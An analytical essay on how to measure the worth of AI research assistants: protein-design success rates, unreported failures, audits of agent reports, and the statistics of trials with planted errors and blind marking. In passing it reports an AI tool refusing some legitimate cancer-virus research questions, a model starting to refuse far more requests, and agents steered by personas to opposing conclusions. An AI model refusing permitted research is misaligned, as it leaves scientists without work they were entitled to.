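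A biologist can plan with that number. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, and the chances are independent, testing 20 designs gives her about a 90% chance of at least one success. She can also compare it with other tools. 凤凰网 notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two sets of experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a laboratory already using RFdiffusion would have gained little by switching to GPT-6.2 for this job. (A newer internal OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, by 43.7% to 27.8%.)

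The rate also depends heavily on the task. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned the sequences of proteins that already bound their targets. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, 128 still bound (70%), as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%). A company could have announced only those two figures to impress people.

Anthropic published a similar count in August 2026. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. A sixteenth target clumped together and gave no usable measurement. Two outside companies made and measured the proteins. The 27% isn't evidence that Claude is better at biology than GPT-6.2, because the targets differed and Claude chose and ran existing specialist design programs instead of working out the shapes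 itself.

OpenAI and its partner used specialised models to help choose the 322 designs they tested, so 10.9% is the success rate after screening. That is still the relevant figure for a laboratory that uses the same screening, because making and testing a protein costs much more than designing one on a computer.

### The missing denominator

Most reports of discoveries give the number of successes but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the success rate. If OpenAI's models tried 400 problems to get 377 proofs, they succeeded 94% of the time, but if they tried 40,000, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. The proofs would be a great achievement either way, because a theorem stays proved however many attempts it took. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend three days of computing on her own problem would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

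Failed attempts mostly become public by accident. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include his conjecture. "Surely they tried it", he wrote, and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the others, but he could only guess. OpenAI's AI later solved a problem that Henry Yuen, who studies quantum information, had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen mentions that he had tried GPT 5.5 on it a month earlier and that it hadn't got very far. He would have had little reason to write about that attempt if OpenAI hadn't succeeded.

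The companies may already have much of the missing information. 新智元 explains that Cogentic keeps a ledger of the intermediate results it has verified and records dead ends so that later attempts can avoid them. A laboratory with such a record could publish how many problems it tried, how many it solved and how much computing each took, without giving away its methods.

Publishing only successes is an old habit in science, but it is more misleading with AI for two reasons. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, so far more failures can go unreported than any one researcher could produce. A new model also lacks the reputation that gives some idea of how often a researcher's ideas work. Even a known success rate for last year's model would be a poor guide, because the rate changes with each release.

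### Company case studies and outside verdicts

AI companies also publish accounts of how particular scientists use their products. In Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026), the biologist Iain Cheeseman describes a fairly routine use. His laboratory switches off thousands of genes in human cells and photographs the results, and software groups genes whose loss causes similar damage. Someone then has to read the literature on each gene to work out what each group has in common. Cheeseman used to do this himself, which took hundreds of hours. Matteo Di Bernardo, a doctoral student, worked with him to build a system on Claude that follows the same steps and gives a confidence level for each finding.

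Cheeseman says that Claude consistently notices things he missed, and that his team can understand and verify them. This is believable because he is an expert in this work. But the post doesn't give the share of Claude's interpretations that turned out to be wrong, or how long he spent finding out. It also reports that Biomni, an agent from Stanford University, took 20 minutes to finish an analysis of genetic data that can take months, but it gives no failure rate for Biomni either. In one blind test, Biomni's design for a cloning experiment matched that of a researcher with more than five years of postdoctoral experience. That is better evidence than the speed of the analysis, but it covers only one design.

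The same post describes a much better test, planned by Emma Lundberg's laboratory at Stanford. It would compare how well Claude and human experts guess which genes affect cilia, the antenna-like structures on cells. The team chose cilia because little research on them exists for Claude to remember. An experiment on the whole genome would then show which genes matter, so every wrong guess would count. The two sides would need lists of the same length, since a longer list would catch more genes by luck.

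Outside reporting can supply what a company's account omits. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) presents the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq as a success story. His team could take up to two years to write a long literature review, but with Claude Science he had produced about ten, and other agents had checked the citations. In an interview with *The Scientist*, Lecoq praised the speed and the record of where each fact came from. He also said that the system couldn't read papers behind paywalls, that people were better at connecting distant ideas, and that he had to tell it to judge the quality of studies instead of counting how many supported a claim. A review with these faults could look complete to anyone outside the field.

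Stephen Francis uses Claude Science to study brain tumours. Anthropic reports that it cut the time for some of his genetic analyses by about 90%, and that his group validated the results independently. He told The Scientist that the system often lists the three next steps he already had in mind and adds a couple he hadn't thought of, though some of its ideas lead nowhere. It also refused to answer some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its safety rules.

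Francis, Lecoq and a third scientist, Kelvin Lau, all said they would keep using Claude Science. Anthropic gave Francis and Lecoq early access, so they aren't a random sample of scientists. Their intention to continue is still reasonable evidence that the tool is worth their time, and stronger evidence than praise, though METR's programmers also chose to use tools that slowed them down.

### Checking an AI's statements one by one

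Expert auditors check a sample of a research report's statements against the data, the code or the cited paper. The share that pass is something like a protein designer's success rate.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad aim, and it works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation.

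About two in five of the interpretations were wrong, and they are the part most people would read the report for. The sample is small and the company organised the audit. The percentages are also out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2025. The gap in accuracy between analyses and interpretations has probably lasted longer, because a program can check a number by rerunning the analysis but can't check an interpretation that way.

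Mitchener and colleagues also report that scientists who worked with Kosmos thought a single long run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. Like the time savings in the surveys of scientists, this is an estimate from memory, and it is hard to combine with the audit. If a fifth of the statements in that work are wrong, its value may depend heavily on how quickly the scientist can find the wrong ones.

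The table compares the reports by how many attempts they count and how people find the failures.

| Work | Successes | Attempts | How people find the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2's protein designs | 35 | 322 | Laboratory test |
| Claude's protein designs | 354 | 1,320 | Laboratory test |
| Statements in Kosmos reports | 81 | 102 | Experts check each one |
| Lecoq's reviews with Claude Science | About 10 | Not stated | Reviewer agents, then careful reading |

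Kosmos has by far the highest success rate and GPT-6.2 the lowest, but the protein designs may be easier to use than the Kosmos statements. Nine in ten designs fail, but a laboratory test identifies which. Four in five Kosmos statements are right, but the reader has to find the wrong ones. A success rate should therefore be reported with a measure of the effort it takes to tell successes from failures.

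### Research that is also a showpiece

AI's mathematical discoveries get a lot of attention. When Levant Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, his post drew more than 20 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Few people who saw it could have judged the mathematics, but they could appreciate that a famous problem had been resolved, just as they could appreciate an AI-generated scene of a dragon over London.

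Some mathematicians think showmanship has affected the work itself. Quanta Magazine reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called OpenAI's October release "a demonstration of power" and urged a boycott of the company. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, changed it to emphasize why results are true and to discourage people from treating the problems as a scoreboard. Other mathematicians were excited by the release, and Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said it clearly included major advances.

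If any research help is undervalued, it is more likely to be routine work, such as Cheeseman's system reading papers about hundreds of gene groups that nobody would otherwise have had time to study. No single group would make the news, and Anthropic wrote about them only because it was selling the model.

Publicity for the discoveries won't necessarily correct this. A tenant who hears that AI has proved a theorem about Yang–Mills theory may try using AI to read her lease, which would be a gain. But she may also assume that a system good enough for physics can't have missed a clause about repairs, and so not check its answer, which she would have to do herself, unlike the physicists.

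## How to set up an evaluation of research help

Suppose a university is deciding whether to buy an AI agent for the staff who clean and analyse its survey data. The answer depends on the university's own staff, its data and how much harm a mistake would do, so discoveries made elsewhere and benchmark scores won't be enough to decide. The university could run a trial in eight steps, each of which avoids a weakness in earlier studies. A laboratory or an independent evaluator could follow the same steps.

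| Step | Weakness it avoids |
|---|---|
| Choose an outcome people care about | Researchers counted preprints, but authors may have split one long paper into two |
| Choose what to compare AI with | Usage counts give AI credit for answers that ordinary search would have found |
| Assign AI by chance | Scientists who took up AI early were often more productive already |
| Log prompting and checking time | Programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down |
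| Have blind experts mark the work | Reviewers rated AI reviews knowing that AI had written them |
| Plant errors | Teams with an AI assistant reproduced as many numbers as teams without one, but found fewer major errors |
| Follow up months later | AI research ideas looked better than human ones until people tried them |
| Publish failures | Companies announced proofs without saying how many problems they had tried |

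### The outcome and the comparison

The main outcome should be something the university wants more of, such as survey analyses that a colleague has checked and accepted, rather than lines of code. Time per job is a useful outcome only if the work is equally good with and without AI. In METR's second experiment, some programmers said that AI changed the quality of their code and how much documentation and testing they did. Measuring time until a colleague accepts the job makes the times more comparable.

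Before the trial starts, the university should write down its main outcome and how it will calculate the effect. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The choice of calculation also affects the result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's first experiment and got a slowdown of 24% instead of 19% by defining the effect differently. It also estimated that AI helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of the jobs, a wide range because nobody did the same job both with and without AI. If the university wants to know which jobs suit AI, it has to name the kinds of job in advance and collect enough of each.

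Researchers disagree about what to compare AI with. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how much AI helps people. Some limited their comparison group to web search, while others provided human experts or other software. The size of the gain depends on this choice, as the made-up figures below show for an agent that does a job in 2.5 hours.

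| Comparison | Hours per job | Hours the agent saves | What the university learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 1.5 | Whether AI helps at all |
| Ordinary web search | 3.5 | 1.0 | Whether staff who only search should switch |
| Last year's model | 3.0 | 0.5 | Whether to upgrade |

If most of the university's staff already use last year's model, the new one saves them half an hour per job, and a seller who claims an hour and a half is exaggerating. "Ordinary search" also needs a definition, because Google's search engine now has a chatbot mode.

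### How many jobs the trial needs

The simplest design is to toss a coin for each job to decide whether the person may use AI on it. The number of jobs needed depends on the size of effect the university wants to detect, such as a 20% cut in working time.

Statisticians usually analyse the logarithm of the time, because a 20% cut then has the same size whether a job takes one hour or ten. The size is ln(0.8), or −0.223. Suppose the log times have a standard deviation of 0.8. If a typical job takes four hours, about two thirds of jobs then take between 1.8 and 8.9 hours. The number of jobs needed in each group is:

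n = 15.7 × (spread ÷ effect)² = 15.7 × 0.8² ÷ 0.223² ≈ 202

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The trial therefore needs about 404 jobs in all.

| Design | Calculation | Jobs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each job, 20% cut | 15.7 × 0.8² ÷ 0.223² | 202 |
| Half the effect on the log scale (a 10.6% cut) | 202 × 4 | 808 |
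| Coin toss for each person, 10 jobs each, 20% cut | 202 × 2.8 | 566 |
| Coin toss for each job, with forecasts, 20% cut | 202 × (1 − 0.6²) | 129 |

Small effects require large samples because the formula divides by the square of the effect. Assigning people instead of jobs also increases the number of jobs needed, because ten jobs by one person provide less information than ten jobs by ten people. If each person does ten jobs and the results of any two jobs by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number of jobs is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the trial needs about 57 people in each group.

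Forecasts take little effort to collect and reduce the number of jobs the evaluation needs. Before the coin toss, each person estimates how long the job will take, and the analysis adjusts for the estimate. The forecasts by METR's programmers had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is the same on the log scale, adjusting for forecasts removes 36% of the variance, so 129 jobs per group are enough.

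A small trial in Japan shows the risk of planning an evaluation around an optimistic estimate of the time saved. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, had five experienced reviewers extract information from papers on mpox, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. They planned for a saving of 10 minutes per paper, which they calculated would take 20 evaluations to detect. The best estimate was a useful saving of 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a gain of 17.3, so chance could explain the result. Times varied more than the team had assumed. Even without that extra variation, detecting a saving of 7.9 minutes instead of 10 takes 1.6 times as many evaluations.

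A short pilot would give the university its own estimate of the spread. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested piloting with AI agents in place of participants, which is a cheap way to find a badly worded task or an unintended shortcut. But agents work differently from people, so the pilot still needs a few staff to measure the spread.

### Changing models, uneven skills and forbidden AI

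One of the researchers interviewed found that a model had started refusing far more requests during preparations for a trial, although its name hadn't changed. If a model changes like this during a three-month trial, participants might in effect use several different tools.

Ideally, the university should get the developer to guarantee that one version of the model will stay available until the trial ends. If it can't, it should record the version and date of every session and run both groups over the same weeks. If an update reaches every AI user at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result covers more than one version of the product. The developer will probably have released a better model by the time the university publishes. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for shared libraries of standard tasks, which would let institutions repeat a trial without designing it again. However,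 researchers may settle on tasks that are easy to measure.

Staff also differ in how well they use AI. A researcher at an AI company told the interviewers that complete novices would probably show little gain, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. The university can test everyone's skill beforehand, offer training, and draw lots separately among experienced and inexperienced users so that the groups being compared have a similar mix of the two. It should report separate results for each kind of user only if it has enough jobs from both.

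The comparison group may secretly use AI. This is harder to prevent than secret use of an experimental drug, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. The practitioners suggest lending out laptops that block AI sites, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Some also remove the rule-breakers from the data, but this is risky because they may be the people with the hardest jobs, and removing them would make the comparison group look faster than it was.

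It's safer to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and correct for rule-breaking afterwards. In the ICML reviewing experiment, so many reviewers ignored the ban that reported AI use differed between the groups by only 69 percentage points. With the same gap in the university's trial, a true 20% cut in time would look like a cut of about 14%. Dividing the measured effect on the log scale by 0.69 recovers the 20%, if AI helps the rule-breakers as much as everyone else. But detecting the diluted effect takes about 424 jobs per group (202 ÷ 0.69²).

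METR's trouble in keeping a no-AI group suggests that many staff would refuse to give up tools they already use. A phased release avoids asking them to. If the university buys 200 licences, it can draw lots to decide who gets one in January and who waits until July, and compare the two groups in between. This compares the new tool with whatever people were using before, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy. One of the practitioners considers phased releases a neglected opportunity, since companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once anyway.

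### Time logs and the cost of missed errors

The log should record the time spent on writing prompts, waiting, checking, repairing and starting again by hand separately, because these are the terms in the net-benefit formula. A single total would show that AI had slowed someone down but not why. Screen recordings of a sample of jobs will show how accurate the log is. When people run several agents at once, nobody can say how long each job took, so it is better to count the accepted analyses each person finishes in a month.

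The university can't assume that people check their sources. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they pasted references into their papers without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The samples are small, and the true shares could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit such habits. For work that relies on sources, software can record whether the user opened each one.

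Time saved is easy to misread because skipping the checks also saves time. Lijo therefore reports it together with the extra errors that get past the user, and combines the two into a break-even cost per error:

break-even cost = time saved per job ÷ extra undetected errors per job

In the earlier example, the researcher saves 1.55 hours per job before counting undetected errors, and 5% of jobs contain one. She therefore breaks even if a typical undetected error does as much harm as losing 1.55 ÷ 0.05 = 31 hours of work. AI is worth using if the harm is less than that, which she can judge better than the people running the trial. The harm may be greater if the error is in a merge that feeds a published analysis, but it is much smaller for a chart in an internal newsletter.

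### Blind marking

Participants will know whether they have AI, and may work differently because they expect it to help. Only a comparison between two models can avoid this, since the university needn't tell people which one they have. Markers can work blind in any trial if someone first removes clues such as a chatbot's usual headings. At least two experts should mark each piece of work so that the university can see how often they agree.

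The test also has to be hard enough to separate good work from bad. In the mpox trial, a specialist who didn't know which reviewers had used AI judged all 20 extractions correct, even though the model had received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one. This suggests that the test asked for things any reader would find near the beginning, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI harms accuracy on harder questions.

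An expert who reads only one analysis may not notice that a scientist steered an AI agent towards the result she wanted. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing personas, and the agents reached opposing conclusions on the same four research questions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then marked 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that AI had done the work. They judged analyses on both sides of every question to be sound.

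One answer is to include some artificial survey data with effects the organisers built in, so that the markers can check the conclusion as well as the method. Another is to have several people in each group analyse the same file, and see whether AI makes their conclusions vary more or less.

### Planted errors

Natural errors are rare and hard to find, so a trial needs to plant some, as researchers have done to test peer reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used this method with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors were given six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got sound advice, a gap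 of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. It shows that training didn't protect them from bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then used the same method to test a remedy. All 72 doctors got advice with mistakes in three of six cases, and half also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The university could test its own checking tools the same way before relying on them.

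Planted errors show how often people miss a mistake when there is one, but not how often AI misleads people, because half the cases contain a mistake, far more than most users meet in practice. For the net-benefit formula, the university has to multiply the share of planted errors that staff miss by the agent's own error rate. If staff miss 40% of them and the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs, about 4% of jobs will contain an undetected error, just over the 3.9% at which the researcher with the survey files stops gaining.

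The organisers also need to choose the right kinds of error, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as changing it. For example, he cut the sentence that explained how one paper's main measure was calculated. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

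An AI's data analysis can go wrong in the code or in the description of its result. In the user study in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), some statements misreported the result of correct code, and others came from code that left out a necessary filtering step. A user can catch a misreported result by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the analysis to notice a missing step. Participants also tended to think statements were more accurate when the system showed citations, so a trial should check whether people open citations or are merely reassured by them.

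Counting only the errors that people catch would reward anyone who objects to everything. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's papers and caught 66 of the errors, while another made 512 and caught 71. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker more fully. It planted 90 mistakes to see how many the checker missed, and examined 316 problems the checker had reported in 60 published papers to see how many were real. The university can likewise count how often its staff "correct" something that was right.

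The organisers should run the evaluation on practice files and tell participants about any planted errors afterwards. Otherwise, an error could end up in someone's published work.

### Following up and publishing

Six months later, the university should find out how many analyses people used, abandoned or had to repair. People can't report errors they haven't found, so an independent analyst should also redo a random sample of the analyses from the raw data. If 5% of analyses contain a hidden error, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, compared with about 5% for a sample of 60.

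In *AI Usage in Research and Attitudes Towards AI*, Brodeur and Valenta (2025) registered a plan to follow up their experiment on checking published research by surveying its roughly 290 participants 5 to 14 months later about how they used AI and what they thought of it. The experiment had randomly assigned who worked with AI for seven hours, so any lasting difference between the groups would be an effect of that experience. But a survey of habits and attitudes can't show whether anyone's research improved.

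Registering a trial means publishing the plan before the results are in. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed the main outcome or never reported it. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers didn't expect to publish, because of commercial secrecy or security. One practitioner recommends writing the right to publish into the contract with the AI company, though a researcher who depends on the company for access may have little power to insist. If some details are dangerous, researchers can publish the design and main result and show the rest only to approved readers.

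Without registration, people can only infer which trials are missing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools studies of AI in programming, uses a standard test for a shortage of small studies with disappointing results. It found no sign of such a shortage for learning outcomes, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out unpublished trials.

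A flawed trial is still worth publishing with its data. Because METR's data were public, TFD could reanalyse its second experiment and Lijo could reanalyse its first.

### Comparing research help with showpieces

A fair comparison gives the same people both kinds of tool on the same budget. For example, 200 people could each get $20 of computing a month for two months. They would spend one month's budget on research help and the other's on pictures, videos and one-prompt games, in random order. The budget matters because a video can use far more computing than an answer. If each tool had different users, the result would depend on who signed up, since film fans and doctoral students want different things.

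The organisers then need a common measure of value, which a choice experiment can supply. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimated an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026 and a median of about $11. The average is much higher than the median because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% turned down even $500.

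In the survey, people who used AI for technical help, information or practical guidance valued it significantly more, other things being equal, while those who used it for writing or for pictures and other media did not. This gives some support to the view that research help is worth more than eye-catching generation, but people who used AI for self-expression also valued it more, which is hardly a research use. The survey also compared people rather than uses, since someone who both makes pictures and looks things up gave one price for everything. The prices were hypothetical too, because nobody actually had to give up the tools.

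The trial could offer each participant real money to give up one kind of tool, chosen at random, and carry out some of the offers. It should report both the average and the median. If a few researchers would refuse $500 while most people would give up research help for $5, research help could have a higher average value than generation but a lower median.

A funny video is worth most on the day someone makes it, while the value of an analysis may become clear only when a colleague uses it or finds a mistake. The organisers should therefore survey users at the end of each month and again several weeks later, when they show each person a random handful of things that person made or found with each tool. Before the second round, an expert should check the research answers and tell the user which were wrong. The organisers should also survey friends who watched the videos and colleagues who relied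 on the analyses, because they receive some of the value and harm.

One such trial wouldn't settle the matter for long. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that generative AI was worth a total of $183 billion a year to American users in July 2026, up from $172 billion in March, but the average user's valuation fell slightly over those months.

### Registered trials

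Some registered trials already follow several of these steps. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, Huang, Long and Pi (2025) planned to have 400 students in economics and related fields write research proposals, with up to two hours for each proposal. Everyone would write the first proposal without AI, to measure their skill. By the last round there would be four groups of 100, with AI, with training in AI, with both or with neither, to separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The researchers planned to record participants' screens to enforce the rules and to hide participants' names from the markers. The registration lists an end date of December 2025 and no results. Proposals are quick to mark, but Si and colleagues found that they are a poor guide to finished projects.

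*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) is a longer trial of a tool that gives economists detailed feedback on their papers. It is due to follow PhD students and junior economists for 24 months, and its registration runs to June 2028. The outcomes include papers submitted and job satisfaction, and the investigators later added journal invitations to revise a paper and rejections without review. The comparison group can use general-purpose AI, so the trial measures what a specialised tool adds beyond a chatbot.

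The first plan was for 128 people, enough to detect a gain of half a standard deviation (15.7 ÷ 0.5² is about 63 per group). The investigators have since raised the target to 504 because they also want to know whether the tool helps students more than it helps junior economists, and comparing two gains takes about four times as many people as measuring one. They will give the comparison group the tool after a year, which makes recruiting easier but leaves only the first year for a clean comparison, and few economics papers get from first draft to publication in that time. If the true gain is a fifth of a standard deviation, the trial would need 393 people per group to detect it, and could easily end in 2028 with an inconclusive result.
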